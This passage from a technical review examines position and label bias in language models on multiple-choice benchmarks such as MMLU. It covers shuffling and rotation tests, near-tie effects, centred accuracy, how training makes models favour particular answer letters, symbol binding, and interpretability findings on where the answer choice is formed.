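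In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU, where the correct answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters. It scored 67.6% normally, 67.1% without letters, 64.6% with the options shuffled, and 23.8% with both changes. They took the last score to mean that the model could no longer use shortcuts, but losing a preference cannot lower the score by 44 points on a roughly balanced test, and a model that scores 67% without letters evidently doesn't depend on them. A fault in matching unlabelled answers back to shuffled options would also produce a score near chance.

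### Falls that the measurement produces

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the order of MMLU's answer options twice. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original and the shuffled version, then averaged the scores over the two shuffles. All ten models scored lower than on the original. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell the least, from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Falcon 40B Instruct fell the most, from 54.7% to 39.8%.

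This score can never be higher than the original accuracy, because it only removes questions. Gupta and colleagues designed it to remove lucky guesses, which explain most of the drop. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, it gets both versions of a guessed question right one time in 16, so its new score is $k + (1-k)/16$. For a model with an original accuracy of 80.3%, this predicts 75.4%, almost exactly the measured score. For Llama 3 8B Instruct it predicts 58.0%, which is also the measured score. The other eight models' scores fell between one and four points further than predicted. The formula is the same for a model that picks A on every question it can't answer, so the score cannot show whether a model has a preference.

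The same arithmetic explains much of why the models lost more of their score on problem-solving subjects such as high school mathematics. Gemma 7B Instruct lost 43% of its score on these subjects, but its original accuracy on them was only 38.9%, and a model with that accuracy would lose 39% through luck alone.

Random variation between runs also inflates the flip rate. A model that departs from its usual answer 5% of the time, whatever the order, will flip on about 19% of questions over four runs. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested four models through hosted services and note that these services may give different answers to the same prompt, even with sampling turned off. To control for this, researchers can run the original order as many times as there are rotations and compare the two flip rates.

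### When shuffling makes a question harder

Gupta and colleagues found that over 95% of MMLU questions listed their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Shuffling removes that order. Test designers advise against random orders for people because they can make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. Shuffling may lower a model's accuracy for the same reason, even if the model doesn't favour any letter.

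"All of the above" is a more obvious case, since it makes little sense at the top of a list. It also distorts comparisons between letters even without shuffling. In a sample of 1,140 MMLU questions, Hanna and Feng found 41 whose correct answer was an option of this type, and 37 of those were under D. In one of their set-ups, GPT-4.1 mini was given one option at a time, without letters, and rated how likely it was to be correct. Its accuracy was 77.4% on questions with answer D, against 83.5% to 86.6% for the other letters. A bias against the letter D can't explain the gap, because the model was never shown the letters. Without the 41 questions, its accuracy on the D group rose to 82.6%.

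Reordering can lower accuracy by disrupting questions whose options refer to each other or have a natural order. A researcher can drop those questions and check whether accuracy still falls. Accuracy can also differ between letters because some letters happen to hold the correct answers to harder questions. Full rotation removes that difference by placing each question's correct answer under every letter once, so that each question is compared with itself.

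### Undecided models and near-ties

A model can also change its answer because it scores two options about equally. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) used the correct answers to find the option orders that gave GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT their highest and lowest accuracy. On a logical deduction task, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in the normal order, and its best and worst orders were 13.1 points apart. InstructGPT scored 64.0% in the normal order, and its gap was 74.1 points.

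They conjecture that order sensitivity arises only when a model is undecided between its top two or three options and a position bias, which may vary from question to question, tips the balance. In support of the first condition, the gap was larger on tasks where the models made more errors. Over 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order also affected InstructGPT. One such question was what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, with both "overpriced" and "expensive" among the options. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. That figure is weak evidence without the rate for stable questions, since a model might say yes to nearly everything.

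For the second half, they kept only the model's top two options, in their original order. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4's top two included the correct answer 95.1% of the time, yet its accuracy was 84.2% with two options and 84.3% with all five. They count this as evidence of position bias, but a model that couldn't choose between the two would give the same result. Changing where the top two appear gives better evidence. Putting them first and last produced 62.9% of GPT-4's full gap on CommonsenseQA, while keeping them next to each other and reordering the rest produced 22.7%.

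Uncertainty and preference can therefore combine to cause errors. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the logit of whatever option is under A. A wrong option under A that trailed the correct one by 0.1 now wins, while one that trailed by 1.0 still loses. The same small preference can lower accuracy a lot on a hard test and not at all on an easy one, because the fall depends on both the size of the preference and the number of near-ties.

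Ok and colleagues found direct evidence for the role of near-ties by comparing the probabilities of the top two options in the original order. In a typical pairing of model and benchmark, a randomly chosen question whose answer flipped had a smaller gap between the two than a randomly chosen stable question about 85% of the time. In the radiator question, for example, "heat" still had a probability of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in the three rotations that Phi-3-mini got wrong.

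They also show how to separate the two ingredients. Under full rotation, a stable question puts one answer on each letter, so only flipping questions can make the overall letter counts uneven. If $f$ is the distribution of all answers over the letters and $g$ the distribution for flipping questions alone, it follows that

$$\mathrm{std}(f) = \mathrm{FL} \times \mathrm{std}(g).$$

The left side measures how unevenly all the answers are spread across the letters, and $\mathrm{std}(g)$ measures the same for only the answers that change. For the always-A model, $\mathrm{std}(g)$ is 0.433. For the guesser it is close to zero, although both models flip on nearly every question. Hanna and Feng also found frequent flips with little unevenness in a real model. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, its flip rate on MMLU fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%, but the spread of its accuracy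 across the letters fell from 5.6 points to 0.8.

A test can control for near-ties by comparing models on identical questions and reporting each model's lean toward a position or label as well as its flip rate. *Maya a1* (2026), a study of order sensitivity in a decision model, uses identical questions because ambiguous ones keep the flip rate above zero for any model. Its base model flipped on 19.7% of English questions and on 36.4% of questions in other languages, where it was close to guessing. Two models with the same lean would therefore have different flip rates if they were tested on different mixtures of those questions.

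### Unusual input that pushes answers to one label

Altering a prompt can create a preference, although tests that do this assume it reveals an existing one. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied the effect of removing words from the input. Their main task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They deleted all the nouns and asked eight current language models to choose from the same one-word answers as before.

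Without the nouns, the models gave one label more often. On MNLI, a standard benchmark for this task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer on 52% of items with the text intact and 87% without the nouns. Muse Glimmer 30B reached 96% to 99% on three datasets. These models were not trained further between the two runs, so the increase came entirely from the change in input.

Part of the fall in accuracy was therefore not lost information. To separate the two, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis computed a centred accuracy. For each version of the input, they take the average score of each label over all $N$ items, subtract it, and only then pick the highest:

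$$\hat y_i = \arg\max_y \left( s_i(y) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j(y) \right),$$

where $s_i(y)$ is the score of label $y$ on item $i$, such as its log-probability. The calculation doesn't use the correct answers. Here is a made-up example with three items:

| Correct label | Raw scores: entailment, neutral, contradiction | Raw answer | Centred scores | Centred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | −1.0, −0.6, −2.0 | Neutral | 0.4, −0.2, −0.2 | Entailment |
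| Neutral | −1.6, −0.2, −2.0 | Neutral | −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 | Neutral |
| Contradiction | −1.6, −0.4, −1.4 | Neutral | −0.2, 0.0, 0.4 | Contradiction |

The average raw scores are −1.4, −0.4 and −1.8. "Neutral" scores highest every time because its average is one point above the next highest, but the scores still vary with the correct label. Centring the scores by subtracting these averages raises accuracy from one out of three to three out of three.

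To compare models of different ability, they then compute the share of above-chance performance that survives,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the accuracies before and after the change and $c$ is chance. Judged by its raw answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its performance on MNLI without nouns. By centred accuracy it kept 49%. For GPT-4o, centring reduced the fall from 28.2 points to 20.9.

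These experiments removed words and left the answer choices alone, so they don't show how often reordering has this effect. The risk is probably small when contents move under ordinary letters, since the prompt still looks like a normal question, but it is greater for scrambled letters and rare symbols. A test can control for this by using the same unusual format in both arms, such as rare symbols before and after the contents move, and reporting the label distribution and centred accuracy for each. Centring assumes that the labels should appear about equally often, so if the correct labels are unevenly distributed in the test set, it would remove some real knowledge along with the preference.

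### Preferences that were there before fine-tuning

Llama 30B, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, gained 15.2 points when Zheng and colleagues moved the correct answers to A. A developer who fine-tuned it and then ran this test could easily blame the fine-tuning for a preference the model already had. That preference may come partly from the pretraining data, but Llama models of different sizes had different preferences despite sharing training data, so Zheng and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, including model size and training settings. In *Order Matters*, a Megagon Labs summary of their own experiments, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also say that finding the root cause would take a thorough study of the training data.

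The minimum control is to test the model before and after fine-tuning with the same questions, prompt and scoring. If the fine-tuned model scores 80% when the correct answer is A and 60% otherwise, and it scored 70% and 50% before, fine-tuning raised its accuracy without changing the size of its preference for A. If it scored 50% in both cases before, the preference is new.

A comparison with the base model can still mislead, because base models are often bad at answering in the required format, and fine-tuning changes much more than their letter preferences. A stronger control is a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned on the same questions for the same number of steps, but with the options shuffled. *Maya a1* uses a matched comparison of this kind. If only the model trained on the unshuffled data leans towards A, the placement of the answers in that data is the cause.

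### How averaging over orders can hide a preference

A common way to deal with order effects is to ask each question in several orders and average the results. This makes the estimate fairer, but the average can no longer show whether the model had a preference. For example, over four rotations of four options, a model that always picks A chooses each answer exactly once, so it appears to have no preference on any question.

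Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem in studies of models' values. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with two options and no right answer, and asked each one 40 times, with the labels swapped in half the runs. They summarised the answers with an index,

$$\text{extremity} = \text{mean over dilemmas of } 2\,\left|P(v_1) - 0.5\right|,$$

where $P(v_1)$ is how often the model chose a particular one of the two options. An index of 1 means that the model always makes the same choice on each dilemma, and 0 suggests that it is evenly balanced. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with the first labelling and in all 20 with the second. It chose each option exactly half the time, so the index recorded perfect neutrality.

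Their check is to count how often the majority letter stays the same when the labels swap, which they call position lock. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, with an extremity of 0.06. Opus was locked on 11. These counts need a baseline, because a truly indifferent model will sometimes favour the same letter twice by luck. Twenty fair coin tosses split evenly 17.6% of the time, which leaves no majority, so the expected rate is

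$$\frac{(1-0.176)^2}{2} = 0.339,$$

or about six dilemmas in 18. The results for DeepSeek and Opus are clearly above that. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which Won and colleagues treat as undetermined.

The lock also depended on how Won and colleagues accessed the models. They first used Opus through a subscription command-line client. When they switched to the direct interface, the locked share fell from 0.61 to 0.39, and to 0.22 with reasoning enabled. DeepSeek's locked share fell from 1.00 to 0.22 with reasoning, and its extremity rose to 0.63. Won and colleagues claim only that the first readings measured the models' responses to the option letters, not that the later readings are the models' true values. These results are a reason to look at each order separately before averaging when testing a fine-tuned model, and to use the same access route before and after training.

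### Questions with no right answer

A model's preference for a letter is easiest to measure with meaningless questions, because the model can't use knowledge to answer them. In the mixture model, these questions set $k$ to zero, so the share of answers going to each letter is $\pi_\ell$. The model that knows the answers to 60% of real questions and otherwise answers A would answer A to 55% of real questions and to all meaningless ones. If a model has no preference, each letter's share over 1,000 meaningless questions should be within about three percentage points of 25%.

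The highest scores on NonsenseQA, the random-word test by Nowak and colleagues, came from models copying the pattern of answers in the worked examples. When dashes replaced the option letters and models answered with the full text of an option, their median scores were 12.5 to 52 points lower. Several scores came close to 25%, but some stayed near 50%, so those models could follow the pattern from position alone. To isolate a preference that comes from training, a researcher would have to drop the examples or balance their answers.

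If deleting nouns can push answers toward one label, nonsense questions made of random words can also do so. The model's preference on these questions may therefore differ from the preference that decides near-ties on real ones, so it helps to check that both favor the same letter. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning also helps, because any effect of the odd input that is common to both versions cancels out.

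Jeong and colleagues use meaningless prompts to decide where to put the correct answers in a real test. They first ask the model thousands of times to pick one of several options with no content, which gives a probability $p_i$ for each position. They then place the correct answer in position $i$ with a probability $q_i$ proportional to $1/p_i$, so it lands most often where the model is least likely to look. They say that this equalises the rate of lucky hits between models. But the rate for a model that relies only on its position preference is

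$$\sum_i p_i q_i = \frac{n}{\sum_j 1/p_j} \le \frac{1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of options, and the two sides are equal only if the model has no preference. With four options and preferences of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 12.7%, while an unbiased guesser gets 25%. The method therefore penalises biased models instead of putting all models on the same footing. Placing the correct answers evenly does equalise luck: each $q_i$ is then $1/n$, and the sum is $1/n$ for any preference at all.

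## Why training can favour one label or position

The placement of correct answers in the training data can give a model a preference for one letter. This is easiest to see in a classifier small enough to work out by hand, and the same arithmetic gives the strength of the preference that a given dataset can produce.

### A classifier with one intercept per label

Suppose the classifier gives label $\ell$ on question $x$ the score

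$$z_\ell(x) = \beta_\ell + w \cdot \varphi_\ell(x).$$

The features $\varphi_\ell(x)$ describe how well the content beside label $\ell$ fits the question, and all labels share the weights $w$. The intercept $\beta_\ell$ changes the score of $\ell$ by the same amount on every question. When the letters are in their usual order, A always comes first, so its intercept is also an intercept for the first position. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_\ell(x)$, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss.

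On a single question, the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_\ell$ is $p_\ell(x)$, minus one if $\ell$ is correct. The averages over $N$ training questions, with correct labels $y_n$, are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n p_\ell(x_n) - f_\ell, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_\ell \bigl(p_\ell(x_n) - \mathbb{1}[\ell = y_n]\bigr)\,\varphi_\ell(x_n),$$

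where $f_\ell$ is the share of questions on which $\ell$ is correct. Gradient descent therefore raises an intercept for as long as the model's average probability for that label is below the label's frequency. If the content weights are still zero, the two match when $\beta_\ell = \ln f_\ell$, give or take a constant that all labels share. The intercepts have then learned the label frequencies.

A model can learn the content and still favour the more frequent letters. If the features leave some doubt about the answer, and correct options look the same under every letter, as do incorrect ones, then by Bayes' rule $\ln f_\ell$ is still the best intercept for letter $\ell$. In a set where B is correct 70% of the time and each other letter 10%, B's intercept is higher than the others by ln 7, or about 1.95. These intercepts are also best for new questions from the same source, and become a mistake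 only when the frequencies change.

Now suppose that A is always correct. If A's intercept exceeds the others by $t$ and the content weights are zero, the loss is $\ln(1 + 3e^{-t})$. It starts at 1.386, is down to 0.01 at $t = 5.7$, and approaches zero as $t$ grows, so the intercepts can remove all of the loss without any help from the content. Meanwhile, the content weights stop learning. On each question their gradient is

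$$-(1 - p_A)\,(\varphi_A - \bar\varphi),$$

where $\bar\varphi$ is the average of the other options' features, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1 - p_A$ is 0.75 at the start and 0.01 once A has a probability of 0.99, so the push towards using the content is 75 times weaker.

The content weights learn something before that happens. Suppose a single feature is 0.5 higher for the correct content than for the wrong ones on every question, and all the weights start at zero. A's lead then grows at a rate proportional to 4/3 through the intercepts and to 0.5², or 0.25, through the content, so the content supplies about 16% of the lead throughout training. When A reaches a probability of 0.99, its lead is 5.7, with 4.8 from the intercepts and 0.9 from the content. If the correct content is then moved to B, A still leads B by 3.9.

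A pretrained model starts with useful content weights, but training can still teach it to favour a label. On questions that it already answers confidently and correctly, the loss is near zero, so the weights barely change. The remaining loss comes from questions on which the model prefers the wrong content, and putting more weight on the same features would increase that loss. Raising A's intercept reduces it. If a wrong option leads A by 3, the intercept has to rise by more than 3 for A to win. The model then also chooses A on other questions where the correct option leads A by less than that increase.

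### How much loss a constant answer removes

The best constant prediction gives each label its training frequency, and its loss is the entropy of those frequencies, $-\sum_\ell f_\ell \ln f_\ell$. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has a loss of ln 4, so learning the frequencies alone can reduce the loss by at most ln 4 minus that entropy. The second row of the table uses the shares that Xue and colleagues list for the 99,842 questions in the MMLU training set.

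| Share of correct answers under A, B, C, D | Loss of the best constant prediction | Saving | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.386 | 0 | 0% |
| 22.2%, 25.8%, 26.9%, 25.1% | 1.384 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.332 | 0.054 | 4% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.940 | 0.446 | 32% |
| 95%, 1.7%, 1.7%, 1.7% | 0.253 | 1.133 | 82% |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1.386 | 100% |

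(The losses are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

When 95% of the answers are under A, a constant prediction that ignores the question removes most of the loss, but with the MMLU frequencies it removes almost none. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, not the total reduction available, so even a small slope can move an intercept a long way over enough training, but only until the model's average probabilities match the label frequencies. For MMLU, the best intercepts for C and A differ by ln(26.9/22.2), or 0.19, which is enough to decide between the two labels only when they are otherwise nearly tied.

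Label frequency alone can therefore explain a shortcut only when the skew is strong. The direction of the preference also counts against the frequency explanation, because the smaller LLaMA2 model that Xue and colleagues fine-tuned on MMLU gained most when they moved the answers to A, the rarest letter in its training set.

### Networks learn the constant answer first

Training can reduce the classifier's loss through the intercepts or through the content, and there is evidence that networks tend to learn the intercepts first. In *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had to assign several labels to each input. They define the optimal constant solution as the single output with the lowest average loss if the network ignores the input. For the squared error they used, this is the average of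 the training labels. The networks first moved towards this output for every input, and only then began to tell the inputs apart.

They also proved that this must happen in deep linear networks, which stack layers of weights with no non-linear step between them, if the network has intercepts and the data have a certain symmetry. Such a network learns each pattern linking inputs to outputs at a speed set by the pattern's strength, its singular value, so a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long. An intercept acts like an extra input that is always on. This strengthens the pattern "whatever the input, give the average output", which they proved is the strongest, so the network learns it first. People who learned over three days which plants grow on which planets showed a similar early lean.

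Rubruck and colleagues also found the effect in networks without intercepts, which matters because language models often have no separate intercept for A. Convolutional networks (a type used for images) still approached the constant solution first when they learned from ordinary pictures of handwritten digits. The effect disappeared when the researchers placed each digit class in its own part of a larger image, so that different classes had no pixels in common. Features that the inputs share can therefore act as an intercept. Multiple-choice prompts share many features, including the instruction, the layout and the final word "Answer:".

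These networks were not language models. They started from random weights and learned the task after the early phase. The result therefore explains why a label preference might appear before a model learns the task, but the preference might persist for another reason, the vanishing gradient.

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, report something similar in language models. Fine-tuning quickly changed the probabilities a model assigned to topics and styles, using little of the model's capacity, while factual knowledge was learned slowly and needed much more capacity. They didn't study answer letters, but a general bias towards answering A seems closer to a style than to a fact.

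### What one question teaches about the next

A model can only acquire a general preference for B if training on one question changes its answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this effect one update at a time. After a small step on input $x$ with answer $y$, the log-probabilities that the model gives to possible answers on another input $x'$ change by approximately

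$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis on the same framework, $\mathcal{G}$ is the updating term, $\mathcal{K}$ the similarity term and $\mathcal{A}$ the normalising term. For cross-entropy, $\mathcal{G}$ is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with a one at the correct answer. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how far a change in the weights that helps on $x$ also moves the scores on $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities.

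Long answers complicate the formula, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this by considering only the first token, which is the whole answer when the target is a single letter.

Suppose a model gives all four letters equal probability and is then trained on the planet question, whose answer is B. If $\mathcal{K}$ treats all four letters alike and $\eta\mathcal{K}$ is 0.1, B's score on an unrelated question rises by 0.075 and the other three scores fall by 0.025 each. B's probability there rises from 25% to 26.9%, although the planet question contained nothing relevant. Training on a later question whose answer is C lowers B's score again. These changes cancel out over a balanced set, but a skewed set leaves a net change proportional to the average of $\mathcal{G}$, which is the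 mean predicted probability minus the label's frequency. This average is the same as the intercept gradient, even though the network may have no intercepts.

The cancelling is only approximate within a batch, the group of questions used for each update. Xue and colleagues used batches of 64 for MMLU. The share of A answers in such a batch has a standard deviation of about five points, nearly twice the 2.8 points by which A falls short of 25% in the whole set. The last few updates may therefore leave a small preference for or against a letter. This could be one reason why two models trained on the same questions end up favouring different letters, but testing it would require repeated runs with the training questions in different orders.

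Ren and Sutherland use the framework to suggest why fine-tuning strengthens some hallucinations, such as when a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another. Carrying an answer letter over from one question to another would be a very simple case.

### Which shortcut a model learns first

Real training data usually allow several shortcuts at once. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on questions that every shortcut under study could solve. They tested the models on questions where only one shortcut worked.

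In their first task, the models had to mark the answer in a passage of text. The shortcuts were to look in the first sentence, to look in the sentence most similar to the question, or to find the only name or number of the right type. Throughout training, on both datasets, the models did best on questions where only the first-sentence shortcut worked, and most of the rise came within the first several hundred steps. They also learned the other shortcuts to some extent, since they did better where one of those worked than where none did.

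In the second task, which was multiple choice, the models at first favoured the option that shared the most words with the passage and question. By the end of training, they relied more on a single word that appeared unusually often in correct options, such as "and" in one dataset. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, may be able to detect shared words from the start, but needs hundreds of training steps to learn that a particular word is more common in correct options.

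They also measured how easy the task is when one shortcut works, by estimating how many bits it takes to encode the correct answers for a model that learns as it goes. For BERT on the NaturalQuestions dataset, this was 6.3 kilobits with the first-sentence shortcut and about 12 with either of the others. Models don't always prefer the shortcut that needs the fewest bits. RoBERTa on the SQuAD dataset preferred the first sentence, even though sentence similarity needed fewer bits (3.7 against 4.2).

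In these experiments, "position" means a place in a passage, and the multiple-choice experiment didn't include an option's position or letter. The results still make it plausible that a model would quickly learn a rule as simple as "the answer is A" if the data supported it.

### When a learned shortcut helps the true rule

A shortcut that works on most of the data can also make the exceptions more influential. Suppose 95% of the answers are under A and the classifier has learned to predict A with 95% probability for every question. A question whose answer is A now pulls A's intercept up with a strength of 0.05, while a question with any other answer pulls it down with a strength of 0.95, which is 19 times as much. Across the whole dataset, these pulls cancel on the intercept but add up on the content weights, because both kinds of question push those weights towards the correct content.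 The total pull on the content weights is about an eighth of its initial value, and half of it comes from the 5% of questions that are exceptions.

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) found that this remaining gradient can be enough for a network to learn the true rule. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. In a chosen share of the training examples, the largest number had the same parity as the sum, so the shortcut of checking only that number gave the right answer. A run succeeded if the model got all 2,048 examples right in a test where the shortcut was always wrong. The table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded at some point in training.

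| Training examples that fit the shortcut | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

A strong shortcut in the data made the larger network more likely to succeed. A positional shortcut, in which the first number matched the sum, gave similar results (0%, 67% and 77%). Chou and Hoang call their explanation shortcut saturation. Once the network has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it have almost no loss or gradient, so the exceptions dominate the gradient. With 90% of examples fitting the shortcut, they expected an exception to have at least nine times the gradient of an ordinary example. They measured a ratio of 8.8 in the one-layer network and 16.8 in the two-layer one. These measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it, and Chou and Hoang leave direct interventions to later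 work.

This weakens the assumption that a learned shortcut always blocks the true rule, but it provides little evidence about fine-tuning a large model. The networks were tiny, started from random weights and trained for 15,000 passes over the data, compared with three for Xue and colleagues. Even at 50%, where the shortcut carried no information, the larger network never fully learned to add up the numbers, so part of the difficulty lay in the rule itself. A pretrained model, by contrast, can already answer many of its training questions. The second layer also gave no advantage on a task with three classes, where one-layer networks succeeded in up to 50% of runs and two-layer networks in at most 27%.

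The mechanism also needs exceptions, because if A is correct on every training question, none are left to supply a gradient when the shortcut saturates. A few exceptions may be enough, though. Shinoda and colleagues found that the easier a shortcut was to learn, the smaller the share of exceptions needed for a model to do equally well with and without it. Saturation would explain this, since an easy shortcut saturates early and the exceptions then supply most of the gradient for longer, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

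### Knowing the content but not the letter

Xue and colleagues offer a different explanation for errors after fine-tuning. They attribute the preference for certain letters to weak symbol binding, in which the model identifies the right answer but picks the wrong letter for it.

The classifier can represent this with one more number, the strength of the binding $\gamma$, which multiplies the fit of the content $u(c_\ell)$:

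$$z_\ell = \beta_\ell + \gamma\,u(c_\ell).$$

Suppose the correct content under C scores 2.0 higher than the content under A, and A's intercept is 0.2 higher than C's. With $\gamma = 1$, C wins by 1.8. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the content contributes only 0.1 and A wins, although the model's judgement of the contents is the same. Weak binding thus makes a small letter preference matter on many more questions. It doesn't determine which letter the model favours. That depends on the intercepts, which must come from another source, such as pretraining or a mild skew in the training data.

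The two explanations make different predictions. If the training frequencies cause the preference, the model should favour the most common letter, and the preference should disappear when the letters are equally common. If weak binding causes it, the model should be able to state the right content when asked directly and still choose the wrong letter. Training on shuffled options can't show which explanation is right, because it both evens out the frequencies and gives the model practice in binding. Xue and colleagues conclude from such a run that the preference comes mainly from the training data.

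A shortcut can also cause binding to fail. If A is always correct, the gradients on $\gamma$ and on the content weights share the factor $1 - p_A$, so both shrink as the model learns to favour A, and training soon stops teaching the model to read which content belongs to which letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, also treat label bias as one possible reason why a model fails to bind correctly, whereas Xue and colleagues propose that failed binding leads to label bias.

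Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test that separates binding an answer to its letter from knowing the answer. Each prompt states a fact, such as "Corn is yellow", and asks what colour corn is, with four colours to choose from. Every model they tested could write the colour with perfect accuracy, so any error in choosing the letter was a failure to handle the format. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's accuracy on the letters rose from near chance to nearly 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000 of pretraining, but at step 100,000 it still did poorly on harder benchmarks. A model can therefore have either binding or knowledge without the other.

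### How the choice reaches the letter

Interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal computations, have partly traced how a model gets from the option it has chosen to that option's letter. A transformer passes an internal state for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token's state separately.

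Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the same question twice, with the correct option labelled A in the first run and B in the second. They copied the last token's state at one layer from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed to B. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, which has 32 layers, copying the state at layer 24 was enough to change the answer, and a single attention head produced most of the effect. Later layers then raised the score of the chosen letter. The feed-forward blocks raised the scores of all four letters about equally, while a few attention heads per layer produced the differences between those scores.

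Another experiment hints that models process position and label in separate steps. When the researchers changed the labels from letters to numbers but left the correct option in the same place, the decisive layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position. When the labels were random letters such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, even though those letters weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only in later layers. If this account is right, position bias and label bias could enter at different points, and a model could have either without the other.

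Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found attention heads in the much larger Chinchilla 70B that attend to the label of the correct option. These heads appear to identify the label partly by its letter and partly by its place in the list, which would make it hard to attribute a preference to either. Lieberum and colleagues describe their results as rather noisy and at times contradictory.

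Fine-tuning seems to leave this path largely in place. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) read the scores of the four letters after every layer and identified the layer where the model's eventual answer rose most sharply in the ranking. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this was layer 25 of 36, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 26% just before that layer to 87% at it. They then fine-tuned this model and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 8,000 to 10,000 questions per benchmark. The layer stayed the same in seven of the eight pairs of model and benchmark. In the eighth, Llama's layer moved from 23 to 18, where it already was on the other three benchmarks.

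The name overstates how final the decision is, at least for Llama, whose accuracy on one benchmark rose from 59% at that layer to 74% at the end. The model may also have chosen an answer before that layer, even though accuracy was near chance, because the method reads only letters and would miss a choice stored as a position or as content. With Roman numerals, Qwen3 reached only 57% at layer 25 but 77% by the last layer, which suggests, like the experiment with random letters, that more of the processing happened late when the labels were less familiar.

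None of these experiments trained a model on skewed answers and then examined its internal workings. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results describe only successful binding. The closest example of an intercept comes from the much older GPT-2, which tends to answer A. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that Ruizhe Li and Yanjun Gao substantially reduced this tendency by changing a single vector in one of GPT-2's feed-forward blocks.

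## Label and position preferences after ordinary fine-tuning

Language models fine-tuned on the MMLU training set have shown large preferences for particular letters, and it is not clear why. The answers in the set are balanced enough that, according to the calculation for the simple classifier, training on them should produce only a slight preference for one letter.

### Llama 2 on MMLU and CommonsenseQA

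Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2 with LoRA on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They kept the version that scored best on a validation set. The test sets had 14,042 and 1,221 questions. They then ran the answer-moving test, with these results for models trained to give only the letter:

| Model and test set | Original | All A | All B | All C | All D | All E | Mean absolute change |
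|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MMLU | 54.6% | 65.7% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 47.8% | – | 7.7 points |
| 13B, MMLU | 59.2% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 61.5% | – | 3.8 points |
| 7B, CommonsenseQA | 79.8% | 82.6% | 77.2% | 80.7% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 1.3 points |
| 13B, CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 81.3% | 76.2% | 86.2% | 82.9% | 83.7% | 2.8 points |

(The last column gives the published means. The accuracies in the third row actually give 1.4.)

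On MMLU, the 7B model scored 20.1 points higher when every correct answer was under A than when every correct answer was under B. The ordinary test score of 54.6% doesn't reveal this gap, and is almost the same as the model's average over the four placements, 54.4%. In the mixture model used earlier, these figures fit a model that answers 39% of the questions correctly wherever the correct answer is placed, and otherwise chooses A about 44% of the time, C 32%, D 14% and B 11%. Picking the version with the best validation accuracy doesn't prevent the problem either if the validation set is about as balanced as the test set.

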